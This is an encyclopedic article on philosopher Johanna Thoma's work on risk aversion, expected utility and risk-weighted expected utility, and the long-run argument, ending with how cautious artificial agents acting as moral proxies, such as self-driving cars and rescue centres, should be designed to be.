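# Johanna Thoma on risk aversion, longtermism and artificial agents as moral proxies

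## Who Johanna Thoma is, and how decision theory treats risk aversion

Johanna Thoma is a philosopher who works in decision theory, the formal study of choice, and studies how people should choose when they cannot know what their choices will lead to. Much of her work concerns risk aversion, which means preferring an option with a lower expected amount of some good because its possible outcomes are less spread out. Someone who would rather keep $100 than take a coin toss for $300 or nothing is risk averse in this sense, since the toss is worth $150 on average. Thoma has asked whether such caution is rational, whether it still makes sense when similar gambles keep coming, and how cautious people should be when they take risks for others by designing artificial agents or making decisions that affect the far future. One finding connects these topics: caution that seems sensible in a single choice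 can look unreasonable when the chooser considers many such choices together.

Thoma earned her undergraduate degree at Oxford and a master's in philosophy and economics in Rotterdam, according to the University of Bayreuth. She finished her doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto in 2017 under the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum. Jankovic (2017) reported in *Johanna Thoma tackles decision theory* that she won the Governor General's Gold Medal for it. By then Thoma had joined the London School of Economics. She became an associate professor there in 2020, according to the MCMP, the centre for mathematical philosophy in Munich that she had visited as a student. She has been Professor of Ethics at Bayreuth since March 2023.

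According to the LSE, Thoma's early project was to examine whether expected utility theory, the orthodox theory of choice under risk, can be defended as a theory of instrumental rationality, and if not, whether its rivals do any better. Instrumental rationality means taking the best means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. Anyone who defends a rule of choice on these grounds has to show that people who break it do badly by their own standards, not just that they look untidy or timid to someone else.

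### Expected utility, and what utility measures

Expected utility theory starts from the acts open to a person and the possible states of the world, exactly one of which will turn out to be actual. Each act leads to some outcome in each state. A probability function p measures how likely the states are, and a utility function u assigns a number to every outcome. The expected utility of an act A is

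EU(A) = p(S₁)·u(O₁) + p(S₂)·u(O₂) + … + p(Sₘ)·u(Oₘ)

where O₁ is the outcome of A in state S₁, and so on. The theory requires people to choose an act for which this sum is as high as possible.

In her dissertation, *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) works through a simple case. A person who owns $100 can stake it on a fair coin and end up with either nothing or $300. Suppose the utility of money is its square root. The gamble then has an expected utility of 0.5 × √0 + 0.5 × √300, or about 8.66, while keeping the money has a utility of √100, which is 10. The person should refuse, even though the gamble would leave her with $150 on average. Each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, so the $100 she might lose matters more than the $200 she might win. In expected utility theory, this diminishing utility is the only explanation for risk aversion about money.

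Whether it is a good explanation depends on what the utility numbers stand for. In her handbook chapter *Decision Theory*, Thoma distinguishes "realist" from "constructivist" interpretations. Realists take utility to be a real psychological quantity. For Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill it was pleasure and the absence of pain; modern realists usually mean the strength of a person's desires. Constructivists think that only the preferences are real and that utility is a convenient way of representing them. They rely on representation theorems, such as the one John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. These theorems show that if someone's preferences over gambles obey certain axioms, she acts as if she were maximising the expectation of some utility function.

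The choice of interpretation decides what becomes of pure risk aversion, that is, risk aversion about value itself, beyond what the falling value of each extra unit of a good explains. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), a paper that Thoma published in the journal *Erkenntnis* in 2020, has an example with the Cookie Monster, who wants nothing but cookies and wants each one equally. It can keep 40 cookies or give them up for a fair coin toss that pays 100. If utility measures strength of desire, the toss is worth 50 and the sure thing 40, so expected utility theory requires the Cookie Monster to toss. Thoma finds either answer acceptable, because it is not clear which option serves a desire for cookies better. (She adds a limit: giving up a coin toss for 100 cookies is one thing, but risking 99 sure cookies on such a toss would probably be irrational.)

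If utility merely represents preferences, the conflict disappears. A cautious Cookie Monster's utility function is curved and a bold one's is a straight line, although they want cookies equally. Thoma grants that expected utility theory, read this way, allows different attitudes to risk. But on this constructivist reading, "maximise expected utility" no longer works as advice about how to reach one's ends, because anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms already maximises it, and anyone else has no utility function to maximise. A single curve also fits attitudes to both small and large stakes badly. Thoma cites a result by the economists Matthew Rabin and Richard Thaler that an expected utility maximiser who would always turn down an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11 must also turn down any even bet with a possible loss of $100, however large the possible gain.

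### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed an alternative in 2013 that keeps utility as a measure of what people want and adds a separate element for their attitude to risk. To apply risk-weighted expected utility (REU) theory, one ranks the possible outcomes of an act from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. One then starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

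REU(A) = u(x₁) + r(P₂)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(P₃)·[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + r(Pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

Here P₂ is the probability of getting x₂ or better, P₃ is the probability of getting x₃ or better, and so on. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the same result as expected utility. The standard risk-averse example is r(p) = p², which gives a one-half chance a weight of one quarter.

Now suppose every dollar in the coin toss is worth the same, so that u(m) = m. The worst outcome contributes 0 and the chance of $300 contributes 0.25 × 300 = 75. Keeping the money is worth 100, so the person still refuses. Thoma calculates with gains and losses instead and gets −25, which also means refusing.

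The square-root maximiser would also regard this gamble as equivalent to a sure $75, because 8.66 squared is 75, so this choice alone doesn't show which person is which. Their choices differ when they are richer. If each starts with $200, the same bet ends at $100 or $400. The square-root maximiser compares an expected utility of 15 with √200, about 14.1, and accepts. The REU maximiser compares 100 + 0.25 × 300 = 175 with 200 and still refuses. The square-root maximiser refused the first bet because of how much the lost dollars would have mattered, whereas the REU maximiser refused it because of the risk.

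Buchak treats r as something like a character trait that places a person between prudence and venturesomeness, and she thinks rational people can differ in it. Thoma agrees that rational people can differ in their attitudes to risk, but she does not share Buchak's confidence in the theory, which she thinks ends up close to expected utility theory once people take their many future risks into account.

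### Separability

REU theory weakens the orthodox theory's requirement of separability, under which the contribution an outcome in one state of the world makes to an act's value should not depend on what happens in other states. Suppose someone prefers the train to cycling if it rains, and the two would be equally good if it stays dry. Then she should prefer the train when she does not know the weather, however pleasant or unpleasant the dry journey would be. The statistician Leonard Savage expressed the requirement as the "sure-thing principle": a person who prefers one act to another both if an event occurs and if it does not should prefer that act overall.

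The best-known counterexample comes from the economist Maurice Allais. A draw from 100 tickets settles four lotteries:

| Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

Many people choose B over A because B is certain, and C over D because C offers a much bigger prize at only slightly worse odds. No utility function for money fits both choices. With the utility of $0 set at zero, preferring B to A means that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and preferring C to D means the reverse. Within each pair, tickets 1–89 pay the same under both options, and the two pairs differ only in what those tickets pay, so separability requires people to ignore them when choosing.

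REU theory can accommodate the pattern. With square-root utility, r(p) = p² and the utility of $1 million set at 1, B scores 1 and A about 0.99, while C scores about 0.022 and D about 0.012.

Defenders of the orthodox theory often reply that the table leaves something out, such as the disappointment of drawing ticket 100 after passing up a sure million. Thoma accepts that kind of reply in some cases. A person who narrowly misses a trip to Venice may reasonably prefer being bored at home to watching a film about Venice, and her disappointment belongs in the description of the outcome. But we can imagine someone who cares only about money and still has the Allais preferences. And if outcomes may include every feature of the gamble that produced them, the orthodox theory rules out very little.

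### How a series of choices can go wrong

The most serious argument against such preferences concerns choices made in sequence. In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, Thoma presents it with an agent called Frieda, who prefers B to A and C to D. Frieda faces the second pair in stages. A draw first determines whether the winning ticket is among 1–89, in which case she gets nothing. If it is not, she chooses between a certain $1 million and a gamble that pays $5 million on ten of the eleven remaining tickets. Before the draw, she can pay a small fee to commit herself to the gamble.

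Suppose that Frieda would play safe at the later point. If she practises sophisticated choice, she predicts her later choices and chooses now what is best given them. She foresees that she will take the million, which amounts to lottery D. She prefers C, so she pays the fee to get it. But she could have had C for free by not paying and then gambling, so whichever ticket wins, she is poorer by the fee than she could have been. Her case illustrates the standard objection to people who violate expected utility theory, which is that a series of choices can leave them worse off by their own standards, although no single choice was a sure loss.

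A person who practises resolute choice picks the best plan at the outset and carries it out, even if a later step looks unattractive on its own. A resolute Frieda plans to gamble, keeps the fee, and gambles when the time comes. Many decision theorists distrust this answer because she acts against her preference at that moment. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld defended Frieda differently, arguing that the cheaper course was never really available to her as a sophisticated agent, so she did nothing wrong in missing it.

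### Thoma's answer

Thoma thinks the dispute has stalled because the participants have not said which of Frieda's attitudes count as her ends, the things she ultimately cares about. Her attitudes to gambles might be among them, so that she values a safe prospect for its own sake. Or she might care only about outcomes, and caution might just be her way of pursuing them. Thoma argues that the objection fails in either case.

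Suppose that attitudes to gambles are ends. When Frieda reaches the later decision point, the original lotteries are no longer on offer, and she gets what she most wants from what is left. She has abandoned her earlier plan, but on this view she is no longer bound by it. One could insist that her preferences over the original lotteries still define her ends, since she has not changed her mind about them. Then she ought to gamble, and sophisticated choice loses its justification. The economist Peter Hammond had derived expected utility theory by requiring people both to be sophisticated and to choose as they would if they could settle everything in advance. Thoma replies that each requirement is attractive only on an account of Frieda's ends that undermines the other.

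Counting attitudes to gambles as ends also makes it too hard to criticise irrational choices. Somebody with a strong enough desire for certainty could refuse a free coffee that she would receive only if it rained, because accepting would make her morning less predictable. She would do better by accepting if it rained, and no worse if it didn't. Almost all decision theorists, including Buchak, regard this refusal as irrational, but nobody can criticise it for failing to serve her ends if predictability is one of them. The same reasoning would undermine the complaint about Frieda's wasted fee.

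So the objection depends on the other view, on which only outcomes matter in themselves. Thoma agrees that on this view a sophisticated Frieda makes a real mistake. Frieda spends money for nothing, and Seidenfeld's defence does not help her, since only her own policy of sophistication keeps her from the cheaper course. But if her caution is only a way of pursuing money, so is her preference for the certain million at the later point. Gambling there would be an equally permissible way of pursuing money, so she can act against that preference without failing by her own standards. She then avoids the loss and keeps her Allais preferences. Adopting separable preferences would also avoid the loss, but instrumental rationality does not require it.

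Thoma presumes that someone who cares only about outcomes may take any of a range of attitudes to risk, short of extreme ones, until somebody shows otherwise. Much of the argument here depends on this "presumption of permissiveness". In the handbook chapter, Thoma reports an attempt by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew to rebut it. He argues that if utility captures everything a person cares about, she should be guided by her best estimate of how much utility an act will bring, and a mathematical result by Bruno de Finetti supports using the expected value as that estimate. A risk-averse person can accept that expected value is the best estimate but still deny that it should settle her choice, since two gambles with the same expected value can differ enormously in how badly they might turn out. Pettigrew's premise that choice should follow the best estimate is close to the claim she disputes.

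In the dissertation Thoma also asks who does have reason to follow the orthodox theory. Her answer, which explains the title, is people who want their dispositions to stay the same over time and across settings. If Frieda keeps her Allais preferences but departs from them whenever they would cost her a fee, she is disposed to choose differently in different settings. A person who wants steady dispositions cannot do this, so for her the rational solution is to have separable preferences. Thoma reaches a parallel conclusion about choice without risk, where a person with circular preferences can pay for a series of trades that returns her to where she began. She finds nothing odd in wanting to be steady, but holds that instrumental rationality cannot require anyone to want it. She also finds it ironic that decision theorists tend to dislike resolute choice, since their own theory binds only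 people who want to be steadier than resolute choosers need to be.

If several attitudes to risk are rational, people who choose for others need to know whose attitude to adopt, a question Thoma takes up in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022). She has also applied her work to behavioural economics, where researchers try to identify people's mistakes and correct for them. Her forthcoming paper *Some Mistakes Are Irreducibly Diachronic* (abstract on PhilPeople) criticises these researchers for being too quick to call individual choices mistaken. Frieda's case fits the title well, since her error lies in her series of choices. In 2026 Thoma published *The precision fallacy*, subtitled "On the futility of preference purification". Preference purification is the attempt to remove errors from people's choices and recover what they truly prefer. It assumes that each person has a single correct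 set of underlying preferences, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the same desires can support more than one attitude to risk.

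## Deciding whether to take a risk that will come up again

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused because it was too risky, but said he would accept a hundred such bets, since he would then be almost certain to come out ahead. He was right about the odds, because he would lose money overall only if he won 33 or fewer of the hundred bets, which has a probability of about 1 in 2,300. On average, he would gain $5,000.

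In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (*Ethics*, 2019), Thoma starts from this conversation. Many people share the colleague's attitudes, and neither of his answers looks foolish. Thoma argues that even theories designed to accommodate such people have trouble defending them, because in real life someone who turns down one small gamble will face many more.

### Why expected utility theory cannot easily allow both answers

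Samuelson thought his colleague was making a mistake. Suppose the colleague would refuse the single bet at any level of wealth he might reach during the series, from $9,900 below his present wealth to $19,800 above it. If he maximises expected utility, taking the hundredth bet would lower his expected utility whatever the results of the first 99, so he should prefer 99 bets to a hundred. By the same reasoning, he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on until he takes none.

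The conflict arises because expected utility theory can explain his caution only by the shrinking value of each extra dollar. If he refuses the bet, winning $200 must add no more utility than losing $100 would take away, so a dollar gained is worth, on average, at most half as much as a dollar lost. If he would also refuse when he is $200 richer, the value of a dollar must halve again over the next $200. Thoma calculates that by the time he is $2,000 richer, another dollar can add at most 0.2 percent of the utility that a dollar added when he was $100 poorer. The large winnings that make a hundred bets attractive would therefore be worth almost nothing to him.

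In *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, Rabin (2000) shows that caution about small bets commits people to refusing far more attractive large ones, as with the person who always refuses to risk $10 for $11. Samuelson's colleague would have to refuse a bet that could lose him $200 or win him $20,000. Rabin writes that "even a lousy lawyer could have you declared legally insane" for refusing such a bet. The result holds for any utility function on which more money is better and no dollar adds more utility than the one before.

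The economist Stephen Ross showed in 1999 that an expected utility maximiser can refuse one bet and accept the series if she would take the single bet at some of the wealth levels she might reach during the series. Thoma grants this, but she thinks the colleague's answers are sensible even if he would refuse the single bet at all of those levels.

Recent work qualifies Rabin's result but does not remove the colleague's problem. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Calibrating the Subjective*, finds that the result is much weaker when the probabilities are a person's own judgements. Refusing a bet then implies only that she will refuse more extreme and less desirable ones. But the colleague knows the odds, so this does not help him. Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, argue that even in expected utility theory, the utility function can reflect an attitude to "pure risk" as well as the falling value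 of extra money. This changes what the curve means, but his two answers would still require it to flatten absurdly fast. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) finds that when people's choices are noisy, their behaviour with small stakes also leads to counterintuitive predictions about larger ones.

### The same bets in REU theory

REU theory does better at first. Suppose the colleague values every dollar equally and has the risk function r(p) = p². For a single bet, the worst outcome is a loss of $100, and he has a one-half chance of ending up $300 better than that:

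REU(one bet) = −100 + 0.5² × 300 = −25

Two bets can leave him $200 down, $100 up or $400 up. His chance of at least the middle result is three quarters, and his chance of the best is one quarter:

REU(two bets) = −200 + 0.75² × 300 + 0.25² × 300 = −12.5

With three bets the sum turns positive:

REU(three bets) = −300 + 0.875² × 300 + 0.5² × 300 + 0.125² × 300 = 9.375

So he refuses one bet or two, but accepts three or more.

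| Number of bets | Expected gain | REU | REU per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | −$25 | −$25 |
| 2 | $100 | −$12.50 | −$6.25 |
| 3 | $150 | $9.38 | $3.13 |
| 10 | $500 | $235.70 | $23.57 |
| 100 | $5,000 | about $4,155 | about $41.55 |

Thoma gives $4,004.56 for the hundred bets, somewhat less than the formula gives. The difference does not affect the argument, since he accepts the bets with either figure.

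With this risk function, the REU of a gamble equals the average of the worse result from two independent plays. If he plays a single bet twice, the worse result is a loss three times out of four. If he plays a series of a hundred bets twice, wins and losses largely offset each other in both series, and the worse total usually isn't far below the average. The deduction for risk is $75 for one bet and about $845 for a hundred, which is less than $9 per bet. Buchak had already shown that the value per bet approaches the expected utility of a single bet as the number of bets grows.

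Thoma describes the bets as complementary because each is worth more to the colleague when he holds the rest, even though none of them changes the odds of another or the value of another's prize. An expected utility maximiser who valued every dollar equally would find each bet worth $50, alone or in a series.

### From one bet to a lifetime of them

REU theory now seems to vindicate the colleague. Thoma objects that people hardly ever face a risky choice in isolation. People are rarely asked to commit to a hundred meals at an unreliable restaurant, but they decide where to have lunch every day.

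Suppose the colleague can take his bet once a day for a hundred days and learns the results only at the end. If he is resolute, he plans to accept every bet and does so. If he is sophisticated, he foresees that he will refuse on the last day. On the day before, he is therefore in effect considering a single bet, so he refuses that one too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so he refuses every bet and gives up an almost certain gain of several thousand dollars. He would even pay thousands of dollars to commit himself to accepting the bets, although he could accept them all without paying.

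Critics of expected utility theory have often defended resolute choice as a way to avoid such losses, and Thoma adopts it for the sake of argument. She also thinks people often manage something like it. Investors, for example, look at long-term returns even though they could sell at any time. Sophisticated choosers may reach the same answer if there is no known last bet, because they have no final choice from which to reason backwards.

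The next question is how much of the future the colleague should consider. Decision theorists distinguish small-world decision problems, which leave out some relevant detail, from the grand-world decision problem, which includes all of it. No human can work through the grand-world problem, so the philosopher James Joyce proposed that a choice in a small-world problem is rational only to the extent that the chooser has good reason to think she would make the same choice in the grand-world one. Thoma extends this test to a person's own later choices. A resolute colleague fails it if he turns down today's bet as though no others were coming.

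An REU maximiser's choice about one risk can depend on unrelated risks that she considers with it. Thoma imagines a commuter who can cycle, which always takes the same time, or take a train that may be late or may leave time for a coffee. If the train has the same odds and values as Samuelson's bet, the commuter should cycle both times when she plans two journeys together, but take the train every time when she plans three. If she plans two journeys and a lunch together, she should take the train twice and eat at the unreliable restaurant, although the food has nothing to do with the trains.

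A life contains far more than three such choices. Thoma concludes that a resolute REU maximiser who takes them all into account will treat small gambles approximately as an expected utility maximiser would. She says that moving from identical bets to a mixture of different ones is speculation, but gives two reasons for it. Buchak's convergence result also applies if we treat the many risks of a typical day or month as one gamble that recurs. And independent risks partly cancel out, as they do in a diversified portfolio.

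This conclusion applies to small stakes. The additional caution from the risk function disappears, and that caution was the reason for preferring REU theory. Any caution that comes from extra money being worth less the more one has remains, but expected utility theory allows for that too.

### Two ways to keep the caution

A defender of REU theory could let people frame their choices as narrowly as they like. The colleague could then rationally refuse the bet every day. But another person with the same risk function could accept all hundred bets, and a third could group the days differently and accept only some. Thoma does not insist that any of them is irrational, but she objects that the risk function gives them very little guidance and no longer describes the steady character trait Buchak meant it to describe. A very cautious person who looks far ahead will accept Samuelson's bet, while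 a bolder one who considers each day separately may refuse it.

People might have steady habits of framing, such as always thinking a month ahead, and Thoma acknowledges that this would make their behaviour steady too. However, the risk function would then explain their choices only in combination with their framing habits, which REU theory does not describe.

The other way out is to drop the requirement of resoluteness, and Thoma has some sympathy with this. The colleague can avoid wasting money on a commitment by being resolute, but also by paying nothing and refusing the bets on some or all days. Since the bets might have gone badly, refusing them is not certain to leave him worse off. But the same risk function is again compatible with accepting every bet or none, this time even if he considers his whole life.

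Thoma's dissertation had already allowed this kind of freedom to people who do not care about being steady, but a theory meant to capture a steady disposition cannot allow it. She mentions returning to expected utility theory as one alternative, but admits that this may leave much of our ordinary caution unjustified.

### Is a sure million ever sure?

Before the *Ethics* paper, Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, had raised a related problem about the uncertainty that surrounds even a single choice. In REU theory, a gamble's value can depend on how finely one describes its outcomes. If r(p) = p², a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 units of utility has an REU of 5/9. Merging the two lower outcomes and replacing them with their risk-weighted value of 1/4 reduces the REU to 4/9. In expected utility theory, replacing the two outcomes with their average would not change the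 gamble's value. The philosopher R.A. Briggs had objected that REU maximisers lose a valuable way to simplify their decisions, and Buchak conceded, in a reply to Briggs and Pettigrew, that their arguments highlight some drawbacks of the theory.

Thoma and Weisberg apply the point to the Allais lotteries. A person who receives a million dollars may still fall ill, lose a lawsuit or have an unhappy family life, so even the "sure" million is a gamble over possible lives. They gave $0, $1 million and $5 million utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and replaced each prize with a bell curve centred on its utility, with a standard deviation of 0.2. With the risk function p², the sure million then had a risk-weighted expected utility of 0.887 and the gamble 0.900, so the REU maximiser no longer preferred the million and the Allais pattern disappeared. Other powers of p, up to the tenth, did not restore it, but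 reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 did for exponents from 2.05 to almost 2.9. However, a standard deviation that small means a person would have to be almost certain that her life with the million would turn out better than she could have expected without it. Thoma and Weisberg consider even p² rather extreme, since someone with that risk function who values every dollar equally refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299.

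In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) rejects two of their assumptions. One is the symmetrical bell curve. Buchak argues that a million dollars opens up more possible lives while making the worst ones much less likely. The curve for a life with the money should therefore have a long tail towards bad outcomes, and the curve for a life without it a long tail towards good ones. With these lopsided curves, and a utility of 1.3 instead of 2 for $5 million, r(p) = p² produces the Allais choices again for spreads of up to 0.17. The chance that life with the million falls below 0.5 is then about 0.3 percent, which is small but not absurdly so. Buchak admits that this is speculative, because nobody knows how most people picture such sums.

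She also denies that people who answer Allais's question face the complicated problem. In a thought experiment, they are meant to set such complications aside and treat the million as valuable in itself. If they should not do so, the reasoning in favour of certainty does not apply to their real choice, and REU theory is right not to reproduce it there. This defends REU theory as an account of how to reason about sure things, but it helps less with choices outside thought experiments, where almost nothing is sure.

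But Buchak does not defend narrow framing. In the same paper she answers an objection from Joyce about Jacob, whose risk function is r(p) = p². One bookmaker offers to sell him, for 10 cents, a bet that pays $1 with a probability of 0.3. Another offers to buy the same bet from him for 50 cents. If Jacob considers each offer alone, he will pay at most 9 cents for the bet and sell it for no less than 51, so he refuses both offers and misses a certain gain of 40 cents. Buchak replies that if Jacob knows about both offers, he should choose the best plan for the two together, which is to accept both. If he doesn't know about the second offer, she doesn't think it irrational to refuse the first.

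Her reply predates *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, so it cannot count as an answer to that paper. The reply does bring her close to Thoma's premises, since Jacob makes a plan that covers several gambles and carries it out. Most people cannot list the risks they will face next year, but they know there will be many.

### How long the long run has to be

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson replied directly to Thoma in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* (2022). He accepts much of her case and tries to strengthen it. He argues that convergence also occurs when a single choice comes before a long series of different ones, which Thoma had only speculated about. He also thinks the argument depends less on resoluteness than it seems to, because sophisticated choosers often favour the higher expected value too, provided they will face many risks whatever they choose. (Samuelson's colleague is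 unusual because he faces no risk at all if he refuses.) But Wilkinson rejects the step from agreement in long series to the claim that REU theory offers no real alternative.

Part of the problem is that we can't tell how many choices are enough from a result about what happens as their number approaches infinity. Wilkinson considers a choice between donating $50 to a charity that is certain to cure one person of blindness and donating it to one that has a 1 in 100 chance of curing 101 people. An expected utility maximiser whose utility is the square root of the number cured would have to face this choice more than 2,540 times before preferring the risky charity.

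Wilkinson calculates that an REU maximiser with r(p) = p² would switch from the safe donations to the risky ones at only 11 repetitions, but this is wrong. Eleven risky donations have about a 10 percent chance of curing anyone. Squaring that gives a weight of about 1 percent, so they score roughly 1.1, against 11 for the safe donations. Under the formula, the switch comes at around 320,000 repetitions, far more donations than anyone makes. The corrected figure helps Wilkinson's case, and it also limits what Thoma can say about small stakes. Samuelson's bet became acceptable after three rounds because it was so favourable. A person can remain cautious for a lifetime about a long shot that is only slightly better than the safe option, unless their other risks are large enough to swamp it.

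Wilkinson's more important exception concerns high stakes. Suppose someone with r(p) = p² will later face 10,000 coin tosses, each for $2 or nothing. Together they will typically move her final total by about $100 in either direction. If she can first exchange $1 for an even chance of $3, she accepts, because the bet adds very little to the uncertainty she already faces. If she can exchange $1,000 for an even chance of $3,000, she refuses, because the uncertainty from the tosses makes little difference to a bet that large. Wilkinson argues that, however many later choices there are, she will be cautious again if the stakes are high enough.

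Wilkinson's real examples include Harry Truman's decision whether to use nuclear weapons against Japan and Katharine McCormick's decision whether to fund the contraceptive pill. He points out that nobody would reject utilitarianism or Kantianism because the two agree about most everyday decisions. Such cases do not refute Thoma's conclusion about small gambles, but they are a good reason to resist her further claim that REU theory is no real alternative to expected utility theory, since the two theories can still disagree about the choices that matter most.

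Three narrower exceptions remain. However often she chooses, a cautious person will prefer one unit of value for certain to an even chance of two or nothing, but the expected values are equal, so a risk-neutral person would be indifferent. Someone with an extreme enough risk function will stay cautious through any finite series. And people who are sophisticated and not resolute will become cautious again towards the end of their lives, because they face their last choices almost in isolation. Wilkinson compares this to the usual advice to move savings into safer investments as retirement approaches.

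If one person faces too few such choices in a lifetime, the series might include other people's choices. Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* gives a long-run argument about moral decisions that is meant to persuade everyone except the extraordinarily risk averse. In one case, an official can either save 400 people for certain or take a 50 percent chance of saving 1,000 and otherwise save nobody. Over a hundred such decisions, always taking the chance has a 97.2 percent probability of saving more people than always choosing the safe option. Zhao notes that each decision belongs both to the series that the official faces over a lifetime and to the set that people face collectively.

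An official who controls only her own choice may still ask why she should care about the collective series. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, draws an answer from evidential decision theory, on which people should treat their own choices as evidence about the world. If many similar people face similar moral decisions, an official who takes a risk gains evidence that many of the others are taking it too. She is then in effect choosing for a very long series, even if she never faces the decision again. Wilkinson presents this as a new argument for risk neutrality in moral decisions or, for anyone who finds risk neutrality deeply implausible, against evidential decision theory.

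## Setting how much risk an artificial agent may take

An official who decides one case at a time can deny that other people's choices are her concern, but the designers of a widely sold machine cannot, because one design decision may settle thousands of risky choices. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) asks what this implies for self-driving cars, trading programs, nursing robots and other machines that collect information and act on it without continuous human input.

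An artificial agent makes decisions but cannot bear moral responsibility for them. Thoma therefore treats it as a moral proxy, an agent that decides on behalf of a human who is responsible. It is often unclear who that human is, which she calls the moral proxy problem, and she argues that the answer affects how cautious the machine should be. A designer who follows her reasoning has to state the machine's objective, decide on whose behalf it acts, consider the choice from that person's position, set the attitude to risk, and then work out who is responsible for the results.

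### The attitude to risk in the objective function

Designers usually start with an objective function, which scores the outcomes a machine might bring about. For a self-driving car, it would reward a quick journey and low fuel use, penalise accidents, and set how much each matters. The designers then program or train the machine to maximise its expected score. The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines a rational agent in this way.

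A machine that maximizes the expected value of its objective function follows expected utility theory, with utility measuring how well the machine achieves its goals. It therefore chooses an even chance of scoring 3 or 0 over a certain score of 1. A designer could make the machine more cautious by having each further life saved add less to the score, but the function would then value the third life less than the first. A designer who believes that all lives count equally has to make each life add the same amount, and the machine will then be risk neutral about lives. Thoma thinks that writers on artificial agents seldom acknowledge this commitment.

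### Users or designers

The machine might be a proxy for low-level agents, such as a car's owner or a local authority that runs a rescue service, who would otherwise have faced the single choice themselves. Or it might be a proxy for high-level agents, such as designers and regulators, who control many such choices at once. Before such machines existed, hardly anyone had that kind of control, because a driver in an emergency has no time to consult a rule, and few drivers would let the state manage them so closely.

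Much of the writing on machine ethics assumes the low-level answer. In an article for the LSE, Thoma gives the example of the Moral Machine, an MIT website that from 2016 to 2020 collected people's judgements about crash dilemmas. Its creators hoped these judgements could inform the programming of self-driving cars. They assumed that the programmer must answer the same question a driver would face: what should this car do now?

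Thoma uses two invented cases to show that the choice of level can make a practical difference once there is risk, even when cars do not affect one another. What is right in one case may then not be right in a thousand. When cars do affect one another, as in a traffic jam, users and regulators may well agree, because every user can see the benefit of a common rule.

### The rescue centre

In Thoma's example, an automated rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. The accidents are otherwise alike, and the centre cannot draw lots to give everyone a fair chance. A risk-neutral centre would choose the second accident, where the team would save 1.5 people on average. Thoma expects many human coordinators to choose the first, even with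 time to think, and considers that choice neither irrational nor immoral. For readers who disagree, she lowers the chance of saving three people to 34%. The expected number saved is then 1.02, so a risk-neutral centre would still choose the second accident, even though the team would probably save nobody there.

Now suppose a designer must set one rule for a hundred of these cases at once, with independent outcomes. Always choosing the first accident saves 100 people. Always choosing the second saves 150 on average, at the original 50% chance of success, and saves fewer than 100 only if the team succeeds 33 times or fewer. Thoma puts the probability of that below 0.5% (it is about 0.04%). She concludes that insisting on the safe rule would be unreasonably risk averse.

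Going to the second accident means either two more survivors or one fewer, with the same odds and proportions as Samuelson's bet, so the results for that bet apply here too. Someone who values all lives equally and has the risk function r(p) = p² will choose the first accident if there are one or two such cases, and the second if there are three or more. So a designer and a user who disagree may have the same attitude to risk and differ only in how many cases they are deciding.

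At 34%, the designer needs a much longer series. Over a hundred cases, the risky rule has about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the safe one, and this falls to 1% only after roughly 27,000 cases. Someone with r(p) = p² would switch to the risky rule at about 1,600 cases. Thoma uses the 34% version only for the single choice, so these figures don't contradict her. But they show that a designer can't rely on a large number of cases without asking how large the risky rule's advantage is.

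### The lane change

In the second case, a self-driving car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it moves to the right, it has a 0.1% chance of crashing with a car coming from behind, which would kill the two people in that car. The self-driving car's passenger is safe either way. A risk-neutral car changes lanes, since this reduces the expected number of deaths from 0.003 to 0.002. Thoma thinks many people would stay in the lane to rule out killing two.

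Across 100,000 independent cases, staying leads to 300 expected deaths and changing lanes to 200. Thoma puts the probability of fewer than 250 deaths from staying below 0.1%, but it is closer to 0.13%. She correctly puts the probability of more than 250 deaths from changing lanes at about 0.7%. If we treat the two policies' results as independent, the chance that changing lanes kills more people in total than staying is about 1 in 10,000.

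| Choice | Number of cases | Cautious policy | Risk-neutral policy | Chance that the risk-neutral policy does worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, 50% chance of saving three | 100 | 100 saved | 150 saved on average | about 0.04% |
| Rescue, 34% chance of saving three | 100 | 100 saved | 102 saved on average | about 46% |
| Lane change | 100,000 | 300 deaths on average | 200 deaths on average | about 0.01% |

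The lane-change case is weaker evidence than the rescue-centre case that ordinary caution conflicts with risk neutrality. In her Oxford seminar on the same topic, Thoma suggested that a person might stay in the lane simply because they give extra weight to the worst outcomes. In REU theory, that extra weight is usually not enough to make staying the better option. With r(p) = p², staying scores about −0.006 and changing about −0.004, so even this cautious person changes lanes. Their risk function roughly doubles the weight of any small chance of disaster for both options. Among powers of p, only exponents above about 480 reverse the ranking. Someone who stays must either be exceptionally averse to even a remote chance of killing two people or be reluctant to steer towards a new danger, a consideration that Thoma wants to exclude.

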